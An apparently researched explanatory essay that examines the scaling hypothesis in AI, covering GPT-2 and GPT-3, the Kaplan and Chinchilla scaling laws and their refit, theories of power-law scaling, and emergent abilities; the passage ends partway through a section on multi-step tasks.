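# The scaling hypothesis: how far scale explains rapid AI progress, and what it can predict about AI's effects on science

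## What the scaling hypothesis claims and where it came from

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that AI systems become more capable mainly because developers train them with more computation, data and adjustable parameters, using methods that researchers already roughly know. It took its present form in 2019 and 2020, when OpenAI made its language model more than a hundred times larger and the new model did clearly better on most tests. Forecasts that AI will transform scientific research often start from this hypothesis. But the name covers several claims, and people tend to count evidence for one as evidence for the rest.

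### How a language model is made

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Its predictions depend on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. The parameters start out random, and training adjusts them by repeating three steps. The model predicts the next token of a passage, a formula scores the prediction against the actual next token, and a learning algorithm shifts each parameter a little in the direction that would have improved the score. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct next token is already in the text.

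A model is scored by its loss, averaged over many tokens. If the model gave the correct token a probability *p*, the loss on that token is −log *p*. In bits (logarithms to base 2), a probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit and a probability of one eighth gives 3. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is 2 raised to the loss in bits. A perplexity of 20 is equivalent to the uncertainty in a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Developers measure loss on text kept out of training, so that memorising the training text doesn't lower it.

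Compute is the amount of calculation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). OpenAI trained GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that made the hypothesis famous, on 300 billion tokens. Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) gives the compute as 3,640 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is the number of operations done in a day at 10¹⁵ per second, so the total is about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, or six operations per parameter per token.

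This stage is called pretraining, and everything developers do to the model afterwards is post-training. They may fine-tune it on worked examples of a task, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Running the finished model also takes compute, called inference compute, and developers can use more of it by having the model write out long reasoning before it answers. The 2020 hypothesis was about pretraining. Today's commercial systems have also gone through a great deal of post-training, so an improvement from one product to the next may not come from scale in the 2020 sense.

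### Sutton's lesson

A precursor to the idea is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton (2019). Looking back over seventy years of AI, Sutton concluded that general methods that can use ever more computation beat methods that rely on researchers' own knowledge of a problem. He attributes this to the falling price of computation. Researchers who treat the available computation as fixed can make progress only by adding knowledge. But soon after a typical project ends, vastly more computation is available, and the knowledge they built in gets in the way.

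He gives four cases. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Search also succeeded in Go twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, and deep learning later took this shift further. In computer vision, neural networks replaced programs that looked for edges and cylinders.

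Sutton's claim is narrower than the one people now attribute to him. He names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit, but he does not claim that the methods of 2019 would be enough. Several of the successful methods he cites, including hidden Markov models in speech and convolution in vision, were new in their day. His history therefore supports looking for methods that can use more computation much more strongly than it supports ending the search for new methods. He also chose the cases himself, and they include no general methods that used a lot of computation and failed.

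### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-2 a month before Sutton's essay. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) describes it as a direct scale-up of an earlier model, with more than ten times the parameters and data. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and learned from the text of 8 million web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to and other users had upvoted. It was trained only to predict the next word, but it could also do some translation, summarising and question answering, though far less well than specialised systems. OpenAI reasoned that these tasks are a subset of predicting text, so a model should get better at them with more compute and data.

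GPT-3 was a test of that expectation. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, kept nearly all of GPT-2's design but used 117 times as many parameters. Both models are transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017 in which a mechanism called attention lets each position in a text draw on the positions before it. Unlike GPT-2, GPT-3 has some layers that attend to only part of the text. The team also changed the training data by filtering 45 terabytes of web text down to 570 gigabytes, removing near-duplicates, adding books and Wikipedia, and sampling the better sources more often.

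Brown and colleagues did no fine-tuning. They described each task in words, or put solved examples (typically 10 to 100) before the question, and let the model continue the text. The model's parameters stay the same, which is why researchers call this in-context learning. The figures below come from OpenAI and from Brown and colleagues.

| Test | GPT-2, no examples | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, with examples |
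|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage), accuracy | 63.2% | 76.2% | 86.4% |
| CoQA (questions about a text), overlap with correct answer, F1 | 55 | 81.5 | 85.0 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions), accuracy | 4% | 14.6% | 29.9% |
| Penn Treebank, perplexity (lower is better) | 35.8 | 20.5 | – |

The last column drew the most interest because larger models were better able to benefit from examples. On LAMBADA, the examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points and raised the largest model's by 10. As compute grew by another two orders of magnitude, loss continued to follow the trend set by earlier, smaller models. But GPT-3 remained weak at judging whether one sentence follows from another, and on some reading comprehension tests.

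### Gwern's argument

Gwern writes that the paper attracted remarkably little interest when it appeared in May 2020. His essay used it as the basis for a theory of intelligence that he calls the strong scaling hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, once researchers have an architecture that scales, they need only train ever larger networks on ever more varied data. More sophisticated behaviour will follow because it is the easiest way to do well on all of the data.

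Gwern's argument is based on text prediction. People write about a world with causes, objects and a history, so their writing reflects all of these. A model in training learns the simplest patterns first. Guessing characters at random gives an error of 8 bits per character. Matching the frequency of letters and spaces reduces this to about 5 bits, and learning spelling and punctuation reduces it to 3 or 4. With word associations it falls below 3, and at around 2 bits the sentences begin to make sense. (Gwern offers these numbers as illustrations, from watching small networks train.) Further gains are tiny. Always choosing correctly between "he" and "she", instead of guessing, reduces the error by less than 0.02 bits per character, and remembering ten sentences later that a character has died reduces it by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit.

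By Gwern's figure, people predict text at about 0.7 bits per character, and models were still more than 0.4 bits worse. That gap had to contain everything the models could not yet do, much of it reasoning and common sense, so a model would have to acquire those abilities to close it. Memorising would not be enough. A network trained on little data memorises, because it can store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general procedure for addition would take up. Given enough varied data, though, the stored list becomes unmanageable and the procedure becomes the easier way to predict. The loss curve showed no sign of bending at GPT-3, so Gwern saw every reason to keep scaling.

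The conclusion follows if a model predicts as well as a person on every text, a condition Gwern states, but not if the model only matches the human average. By his numbers, reasoning accounts for a tiny part of the loss, so a model could offset bad reasoning by remembering names, quotations and set phrases better than any person. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how much reasoning improves as average loss falls.

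Gwern listed his own doubts. Training might need more text than exists, and the models might be far too small. They might also keep absorbing facts without learning anything deeper, or abstraction might need a different architecture. He thought GPT-3 answered these doubts, but it did so only for models up to its size. In a footnote, he estimated that a model would need about 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute to reach human-level error, though he called the extrapolation irresponsible. He also conceded that, as far as he knew, nobody had predicted in numbers what GPT-3 would be able to do, and nobody could tell what the next model would learn.

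Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), he wrote that the curves had not bent and that deep learning had changed beyond recognition "almost entirely due to hardware and making better use of hardware". He added forecasts for the next two years and has since annotated many of them. He had expected large companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models, and he considers this his most important miss, since the release of ChatGPT contradicted it. Another forecast matters more for the hypothesis itself. He expected that sheer size would make vision models robust against adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool them. In 2025 he noted that this remains unproven and that researchers have abandoned the line of work.

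### Three claims under one name

By now the phrase "scaling hypothesis" can stand for a regularity, for a claim of sufficiency, or for an explanation of the past.

Loss falls predictably as compute, data and parameters grow. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, a manuscript in the philosophy of science, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) treat this as a technical claim about how researchers score models, separate from the practical claim about what the models can do in the world. They find the technical claim easy to falsify, because it is false if someone adds compute and loss stops falling, but uninteresting without a link to ability. That is a little harsh, since they themselves describe how engineers use the regularity to choose a design on small runs before paying for a large one. But the regularity alone is not enough to support a forecast about science.

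In practice, the scaling hypothesis claims that new abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls. An emergent ability is one that larger models have and smaller ones lack, and that nobody predicted. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin object that this claim cannot be proved wrong, because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or at what size. If an ability does not appear, proponents can say that it may appear in the next model. The objection is fair for much of what people wrote in 2020, including Gwern's "I don't know", but a forecaster can make the claim testable by naming an ability, a test and an amount of compute in advance. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin ask for this, and for researchers to register their predictions before the training run. Their other worry is harder to address. A test designed for people may not measure the same thing in a language model, so even a correct prediction might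 tell us little about the model's ability.

Sufficiency is the much larger claim that scale, with known methods, is enough to reach general intelligence. Gwern's strong hypothesis is a claim of this kind. The idea is still current and disputed. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) rejects it and describes it as the assumption behind the past decade's dominant research programme. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) accepts the regularity but denies that one architecture can turn into every other just by growing.

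The explanation claim is that scale caused the progress of recent years, as in Gwern's remark about hardware. Even if true, this would not explain how scale produced that progress. *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like A Child* (2025) argues, with some justification, that scaling laws barely explain how a network comes to reason.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. Loss could keep falling as predicted for years without models ever gaining some ability that general intelligence needs. Better methods could also have produced most of the progress so far, even if scale is enough from here on. Authors use the labels "weak" and "strong" differently, so the labels don't help distinguish these claims. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call the regularity the weak hypothesis. Gwern uses the term for a view he attributes to DeepMind, that researchers must still invent the components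 of intelligence one by one, but that each component will then scale.

### What "scale alone" would have to mean

Gwern's strong hypothesis applies only "once we find a scalable architecture". This condition matters because nobody could have scaled up a transformer in 2010, before it was invented. Gwern replies that recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text one token after another, would probably have worked too, and that the transformer mostly adds efficiency. He grants that large recurrent networks cost much more to train.

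But efficiency is exactly what a better method contributes. If a new design reaches the same loss with a tenth of the compute, its developer is as well off as if the hardware budget had grown tenfold. Researchers call such gains algorithmic progress, and they multiply them into the physical compute:

effective compute = compute × gain from algorithmic progress

The product is useful for forecasting, but it makes it easy to credit scale with gains that came from new methods. "Making better use of hardware" has the same ambiguity, since much of that better use consists of new methods. The idea that differences between architectures disappear at scale has not held up especially well. Gwern thought in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that networks without any attention might catch up with transformers. He later noted that they are surprisingly competitive in research but have remained distinctly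 inferior, and that nobody uses them in practice.

To test a claim about "scale alone", researchers must hold the architecture, training task, data mixture, post-training and prompting method fixed, vary only compute, data and parameters, and record the expected scores beforehand. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 does not qualify, because the attention patterns and the data changed along with the size. The GPT-3 paper contains a better test. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on the same data mixture for 300 billion tokens each, adjusting little besides the learning rate and batch size. On most tasks, performance rose fairly smoothly with size. This is good evidence about the effect of parameters and the compute that goes with them, but not about the amount of data, which they held constant. They also had not published a predicted score for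 each task in advance.

The claim that scaling known methods is sufficient needs more detail before it can be tested. Its defenders would have to list the methods that count as known, or they could call any later invention a refinement. They would also have to set a limit on compute. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) criticizes the lack of one: "Scale will eventually work, but eventually is doing all the work in that sentence." Without a limit, defenders could explain any failure by saying that the model was too small.

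Assessing the claim that scale explains rapid AI progress requires estimating how well the methods of 2018 would have worked on today's hardware, and how well today's methods would have worked on the hardware of 2018. If some methods help only at large scale, there may be no single correct way to divide the credit between scale and methods.

### From compute to the progress of a science

A forecast about a research field needs more than any of these claims supplies. It usually assumes that compute will go on growing at some rate, and then proceeds by steps. The unit of measurement changes on the way, from FLOP to bits of loss, then to test scores, to finished pieces of research, and finally to something like discoveries per year. A smooth curve at the start gives no rate of exchange for the later steps, and each of them needs evidence of its own:

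1. From compute to prediction error: training with more compute, data and parameters lowers the loss, and by a predictable amount.
2. From prediction error to abilities: models with lower loss can do things that models with higher loss cannot, and forecasters can tell roughly which things and when.
3. From abilities to research tasks: a model that does well on tests can also do the work of researchers, such as writing analysis code, proposing hypotheses or planning experiments, reliably enough for them to use the results.
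4. From research tasks to the progress of a field: doing these tasks faster speeds up the field as a whole, and no research bottleneck, meaning a part of the work that AI does not speed up, holds back the rest.

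## From more compute to lower prediction error

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives a model's loss from the amount of compute, data or parameters used to train it. Most scaling laws are power laws, in which loss falls by the same fraction every time the input doubles. In symbols, L = k/xᵃ, where L is the loss, x is the input, k is a constant and a is the exponent. The exponent determines how much more input is needed to reduce the loss by a given fraction. Halving the loss takes four times the input if the exponent is 0.5, but 1,024 times the input if it is 0.1. A power law is a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes, so it is easy to extend past the last data point.

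### The first measurements

A team at Baidu, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, varied the amount of training data. They took networks for machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, and cut each training set into portions, each about twice the size of the one before, over two to three orders of magnitude. For each portion they searched for the model size that worked best. In all four fields the error on held-out data fell as a power of the amount of data. The exponent was 0.066 for models that predict words, 0.128 for translation and about 0.3 for speech and images. At those rates, halving the error takes about ten times the data in speech recognition and nearly 39,000 times in word prediction. (The comparison is rough, because the fields measure error differently.)

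Better methods lowered the curve but did not make it steeper. Two different recurrent networks for word prediction had exponents within about 1 per cent of each other. In character prediction, a change of learning algorithm cut the loss by about 5 per cent but barely changed the slope. If this held generally, a better method would reduce error as much as multiplying the data by a fixed factor. But the team compared only a few designs, and none of their language models was a transformer.

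They also found that their largest runs drifted above the line, which they attributed to poor settings. Retuning the batch size and learning rate usually closed much of the gap. The power law therefore describes larger runs only when they are well tuned. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), a post that draws on its author's experience of training models, similarly criticizes people who now treat scaling as obvious and almost trivial.

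Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, extended the method to transformers at OpenAI, a few months before GPT-3. They varied the number of parameters from 768 to 1.5 billion and the data from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They fitted a separate law for each resource, for the case where that resource is the only scarce one:

- parameters N: L ∝ N^−0.076
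- data D: L ∝ D^−0.095
- compute C, divided in the best way: L ∝ C^−0.050

Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5 per cent. The relationship between compute and loss held over eight orders of magnitude of compute. The shape of the network hardly mattered, since a transformer with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. The type of network did matter, because recurrent networks predicted the early tokens of a passage as well as transformers did but fell behind on later ones.

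Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should spend most of any new compute on adding parameters, with the best model size growing as C^0.73, where C is compute. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. For two years the field largely followed this advice, and developers trained several models larger than GPT-3 on no more text than GPT-3 had used.

### The Chinchilla formula

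Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested that advice at DeepMind. They trained over 400 transformers with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and asked how a developer with a fixed compute budget should divide it between the size of the model and the length of training. They estimated the answer in three ways. They read the lowest loss at each level of compute off the training curves. They fixed nine budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and looked for the model size with the lowest loss in each. And they fitted a formula to all the final losses:

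L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where C ≈ 6ND

L is the loss per token in nats, the natural-logarithm unit (one nat is 1.44 bits). N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens the model reads in training, and C is the compute in FLOP. A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The factor of 6 is there because, for each parameter and token, making a prediction takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and working out the corrections takes about four more.

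The term A/N^α is the loss that remains because a model with a finite number of parameters can only approximate the true pattern of the language, even with perfect training. The term B/D^β is the loss that remains because the model is trained on a finite sample of text. Both terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow.

E, the entropy of the text, does not shrink with scale. It is the uncertainty that would remain for an ideal predictor. For example, a sentence that begins "My neighbour's dog is called" has many reasonable continuations, and no amount of training lets a model reliably predict which one the writer chose. Researchers cannot measure E directly, so they infer it from how the curve flattens. Its value depends on the kind of text and on how developers divide the text into tokens.

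All three methods implied that parameters and tokens should increase in roughly equal proportion. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as DeepMind's Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla answered 67.6 per cent of the questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0 per cent for Gopher.

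Chinchilla's result is better evidence than a curve through existing data, because the researchers used the fit to choose the model's size before they trained it. The test isn't perfectly clean, because Chinchilla also used a better learning algorithm, which helped noticeably in their trials on smaller models. The improvement also counts as algorithmic progress rather than scale, because it came from dividing the same compute differently.

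Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, but many developers now deliberately use far more. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, while a smaller model trained on more tokens costs less each time someone uses it.

### Why Kaplan's advice was different

For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and training it on 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended multiplying both by about 3.2.

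Hoffmann and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps by which training adjusts the parameters. Developers lower it gradually during a run, and a model reaches its best loss only after the rate has come down. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for all their models, and took the losses for shorter training from partway through these long runs. At 10 billion tokens the learning rate was still high, so the loss was worse than in a run planned to end there. This made short training look less effective than it is. The distortion was largest at small budgets, where it made small models trained for longer look better by comparison, and it shrank as budgets grew. The best model size therefore seemed to rise faster with compute than it does. Kaplan and colleagues had tested different schedules and found that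 they made little difference to models at the end of training.

Their models were also smaller. Many had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of Hoffmann's had more than 500 million. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight bend in the trend, so fitting it to small models gives a different result from fitting it to large ones.

The two teams also counted parameters differently. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, because the trend was cleaner without them, while Hoffmann and colleagues included them. This changes little in a large model, but one of Kaplan's small models, with two layers of width 128, has about 0.4 million parameters without the table and about 6.8 million with it. A trend line that starts from such small models therefore depends heavily on whether embeddings are counted. *Evaluating the Robustness of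 Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that Chinchilla's guidance holds up.

### The refit

The constants in the formula held up less well. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI tried to reproduce the fit. They did not have the original data, so they recovered data for 240 of the training runs from a chart in the original paper, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot to within about 0.01.

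The published formula did not fit these points, partly because of rounding. The paper gives β as 0.28, but the value in its source file is 0.2849, and at 100 billion tokens the difference inflates the data term by about 13 per cent. There was also a mistake in the fitting. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, and the program that searched for the best constants stopped too early. One of the lead authors later confirmed this mistake, which also explained why the paper reported margins of error so small that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

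| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.348 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.366 |

The refitted constants imply about 20 training tokens per parameter, which agrees with the other two methods and with the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla. The original constants implied about 70. Some of the new constants are still very uncertain. B, for example, has a standard error of 1,293.

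### What a hundred times the compute buys

Chinchilla, for example, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. With a hundred times that compute, parameters and tokens can both grow tenfold, to 700 billion and 14 trillion. The formula gives the following losses for these two models.

| Constants and model | Parameter term | Data term | E | Loss |
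|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, Chinchilla's size | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.690 | 1.94 |
| Original, 100 times the compute | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.690 | 1.81 |
| Refit, Chinchilla's size | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.817 | 1.97 |
| Refit, 100 times the compute | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.817 | 1.89 |

The loss falls by 0.12 with the original constants and by 0.09 with the refit. Their predicted losses differ by less than 0.04 for Chinchilla and by about 0.07 for the larger model. They differ most in the lowest loss that any model could reach. The original formula gives the larger model a loss of 1.814, which is slightly below the refit's minimum.

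A hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss from 1.94 to 1.81, or 6 per cent, and perplexity from 6.9 to 6.1, which looks like a poor return. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord is pessimistic about returns of this kind in his essay *The Scaling Paradox*. According to the summary in *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, he argues that the scaling laws are rather bad, and that progress will soon stall unless the next models speed up AI research or somebody finds a new way to scale. With Kaplan's exponent, loss falls as C^−0.05, so halving it takes 2²⁰ times as much compute, or about a million times.

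However, a percentage of the total loss is a misleading measure, as Kaplan and colleagues show with a thought experiment. Suppose someone adds a string of random tokens to every text. Nobody can predict them, so the average loss rises by a fixed amount for every model, and any later improvement becomes a smaller percentage of the total, even though the models are no worse at language. The relevant measure is the distance from the floor, and a small reduction in that distance may bring a large improvement in quality. With the original constants, the hundredfold increase cuts the distance by about half, from 0.25 to 0.12. With the refit, it cuts the distance by 56 per cent.

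Returns still diminish on this measure. When a developer divides compute in the best way, the distance from the floor falls as C to the power −αβ/(α+β). That exponent is about 0.15 with the original constants and 0.18 with the refit, so each further halving takes about 90 or 50 times as much compute, respectively, as the last. Ord is right that this is a steep increase. Whether it blocks progress depends on how much ability each halving brings and how quickly compute gets cheaper, and the formula contains neither. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* (Lu, 2026) stresses the cost side. It argues that C is an abstract quantity of work that leaves out how efficiently real systems carry it out, so progress can remain economically worthwhile even as returns diminish.

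Comparing Gopher with Chinchilla gives some idea of how much a small difference in loss can matter. For Gopher's size and data, the original formula gives a loss of 1.99, only 0.06 above Chinchilla's, yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU. The hundredfold step in the example lowers the loss by about twice that difference. This is some evidence for the reply to Ord, but a single pair of models can't establish how much benchmark scores rise for a given drop in loss. Chinchilla was also trained on more than four times as much text, which could help with exam questions in ways that average loss doesn't capture. Despite its higher overall score, Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on college mathematics, formal logic, econometrics and moral scenarios. Two of those subjects depend heavily on the kind of reasoning that Gwern expected models to learn in reducing the last fractions of a bit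 of loss.

### Why the curve might be a power law

Hestness and colleagues expected exponents of 0.5 or 1 from earlier theory but measured values between 0.07 and 0.35. About two years later, Kaplan and colleagues admitted that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their laws, which made it hard to know when to trust the laws. Theorists have since offered several explanations.

One explanation of the power law starts from the geometry of the data. We can represent each passage of text as a point in a space with d dimensions, and assume that a model handles a new passage by interpolating between the nearest ones it has seen. Halving the gaps between points takes twice as many points on a line, four times as many on a flat surface, and 2ᵈ times as many in d dimensions, so with D points the gaps shrink as D^(−1/d). If the error is proportional to some power of the gap, it follows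 a power law in D, and the curve is flatter when the data has more dimensions. Kaplan and colleagues mention a rough version in which the exponent is the inverse of the number of relevant features in the data. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), which Kaplan co-wrote, develops the theory further.

This would explain why different networks had the same slope in Hestness's experiments, since the dimension d depends on the data, not the network. But d must be a hidden dimension, the number of ways in which realistic examples vary, rather than the raw size of the input. An image contains far more numbers than a sentence, yet the curves for images were steeper than those for text. The theory is testable only if someone measures d independently of the loss curve.

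Another explanation, the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues, assumes that predicting text takes a huge number of separate skills, that a model either has a skill or lacks it, and that the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^−(1+a). A model with room for n skills learns the n most common ones. Its remaining error is the total frequency of all the others, which is proportional to n^−a. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the loss above the floor falls smoothly as N^−a, where N is the number of parameters, even though the model learns each skill abruptly.

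The same assumptions also predict the exponent for data. If a skill must appear some minimum number of times in the training data for a language model to learn it, the rarest skill it can learn has a frequency proportional to 1/D, and the exponent for data is a/(1+a). With the original Chinchilla value of 0.34 for parameters, the exponent for data should be 0.25, which is fairly close to the published 0.28. With the corrected fit by Besiroglu and colleagues, it should be 0.26, but the fitted value is 0.37 with a standard error of 0.02. The correction therefore removed much of the apparent support for this simple form of the model.

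*Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, a newer proposal by Liu, relates the loss to the network's width, depth and training time. A language model has to represent many more features than its width, the number of values it keeps for each position in the text. The features therefore overlap and interfere, which in Liu's theory adds a loss proportional to 1/width. Extra layers mainly average out errors, leaving a loss proportional to 1/depth, and a third part of the loss falls as the inverse cube root of training time. The number of parameters, N, grows as depth times width squared, so if depth and width increase in proportion, the first two parts both fall as N^(−1/3). That exponent is close to the refit's 0.348, and the training-time exponent, also 1/3, is not far from its 0.366 for data. The match is encouraging, but Liu proposed the theory when these exponents were already public, so it is weaker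 evidence than a successful prediction would be.

All three accounts produce a power law, so finding a power law does not tell us which account is right. Researchers would have to compare the exponents, which depend on the formula they fit. Kaplan's exponent for data is 0.095 and the refit's is 0.366. They differ mainly because Kaplan and colleagues fitted a curve with no floor, the level at which error stops falling. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) notes that early theory accounted for the power law but not for the floor.

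### Where the laws break

In the Chinchilla formula, D is the number of tokens used to train a model, and the reasoning behind the data term assumes that the model sees each of them only once. Hoffmann and colleagues say that all the runs in their analysis used less than one full pass over the data. Training on the same page again usually improves a model less than training on a new page, and after enough repetition the model starts to memorise, so its loss on held-out text rises. If a developer counts repeated tokens as new ones, the formula will predict a lower loss than the model achieves.

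Kaplan and colleagues trained on repeated data, taking fixed portions of their corpus and continuing until the held-out loss stopped improving. On small portions, adding parameters soon stopped helping. They estimated that a model eight times larger needs about five times as much data to avoid a penalty from limited data. Their fit failed on the smallest portion, about 20 million tokens, where the models began to overfit very early.

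Some repetition seems to do no obvious harm. Kaplan's standard training run processed about 130 billion tokens from a corpus of about 22 billion, or roughly six passes, and only the largest models showed possible signs of overfitting. Chinchilla's training went through its Wikipedia text 3.4 times. But neither team measured how much a repeated token helps compared with a new one, which a developer short of text would need to know.

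The supply of human text limits how far extra compute can lower the loss, and the formula gives an idea of the size of this effect. If the data stays at 1.4 trillion tokens and the hundredfold increase in compute all goes into parameters, the original constants give a loss of 1.87, compared with 1.81 if parameters and data grow together. With that much data, no number of parameters could bring the loss below 1.85.

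Extrapolation is a separate problem. The largest of Hoffmann's nine fixed budgets was 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Training Chinchilla took almost 200 times as much, and the larger model in the example would take nearly 20,000 times as much. Chinchilla's success shows that the advice on model size still held at Chinchilla's scale. It is only a weak check on the curve, because Hoffmann and colleagues had just two comparable runs at that scale and none between it and their largest fixed budget. They also saw the best model size bend below a straight line at high compute, but left this out of their formula.

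A formula that fits well inside the tested range may still predict poorly outside it. Quite different models can fit the same data about equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) applies this idea to scaling laws. *Skaling* (2026) compares formulas on several sets of training runs. The Chinchilla formula's error was about three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it on one set, and about six times as large on another. The paper's own formula, which combines features of Kaplan's and Hoffmann's, did better in most of the comparisons, but its errors also grew farther from the fitted range.

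Kaplan and colleagues recognized that their scaling laws had to fail at some point. If developers followed their advice, data would grow only as C^0.26, where C is compute. Under the data law, loss could then fall no faster than about C^−0.03, but the compute law has it falling as C^−0.05. The compute law therefore eventually predicts a lower loss than the data allows. They estimated that this would happen at around 10⁴ petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, and described that point as many orders of magnitude away. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented four months later, used more than a third of that compute.

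## From lower prediction error to new abilities

A scaling law predicts a model's average loss over every token in a test set, and most of those tokens have little to do with any ability that people care about. Suppose that one token in a hundred requires a step of reasoning, and that a new model's average loss is 0.01 nats lower than the old one's. If the improvement is spread evenly, the probability of each correct token rises by about 1 per cent, which is too small a change to notice. If it all falls on the reasoning tokens, their loss drops by 1 nat and the probability of the right step rises by a factor of 2.7. Average loss is the same in both cases and only tests of particular abilities can distinguish them, so researchers have tried to work out how test scores change as models grow and loss falls.

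### Abilities that appear suddenly

Arithmetic was an early example. Brown and colleagues gave their eight models arithmetic problems written as plain text, preceded by a few solved examples. The model with 13 billion parameters got two-digit addition and subtraction right about half the time, and every other kind of problem less than 10 per cent of the time. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 100 per cent on two-digit addition, 80 per cent on three-digit addition and 25 per cent on four-digit addition. Loss had fallen smoothly from one model to the next, with no jump to match the one in arithmetic scores.

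*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of cases like this from GPT-3, Gopher, Chinchilla, LaMDA and PaLM. It calls an ability emergent only if nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from smaller models' scores. On the MMLU test, models trained with about 10²² FLOP did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did far better. Another test, Word in Context, asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest versions of GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance, which could have suggested that this type of network was unsuited to the task. PaLM then beat chance with 540 billion parameters and about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

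Abilities also appeared at different amounts of compute in different model families. Arithmetic scores began to climb at about 2 × 10²² FLOP in GPT-3 and at about 10²³ in LaMDA, so a threshold found in one family does not reliably predict the threshold in another. Wei and colleagues suspected that the jumps were partly due to how the tasks were scored. On several tasks, the models' loss on the correct answers had been falling steadily while their scores remained at chance. But the team could not tell from this at what size a score would start to rise.

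### Twenty steps in a row

A test that gives credit only for a completely correct answer can make steady improvement look sudden. If a task has 20 steps that must all be correct, and a model gets each step right with probability p regardless of the earlier steps, its chance of finishing the task correctly is p²⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Task of 5 steps | Task of 20 steps | Task of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
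| 0.8 | 33% | 1.2% | 2 in 10 billion |
| 0.9 | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% | 37% |

On the 20-step task, the first of three successive models almost always fails, the second succeeds occasionally, and the third succeeds most of the time. On the 100-step task, the first two models seem equally incapable, although the second makes half as many mistakes. Small tests make such progress even harder to see. If a model's true success rate is 1.2 per cent, a 50-question test will yield no correct answers more than half the time, and the tester may well conclude that the model lacks the ability.

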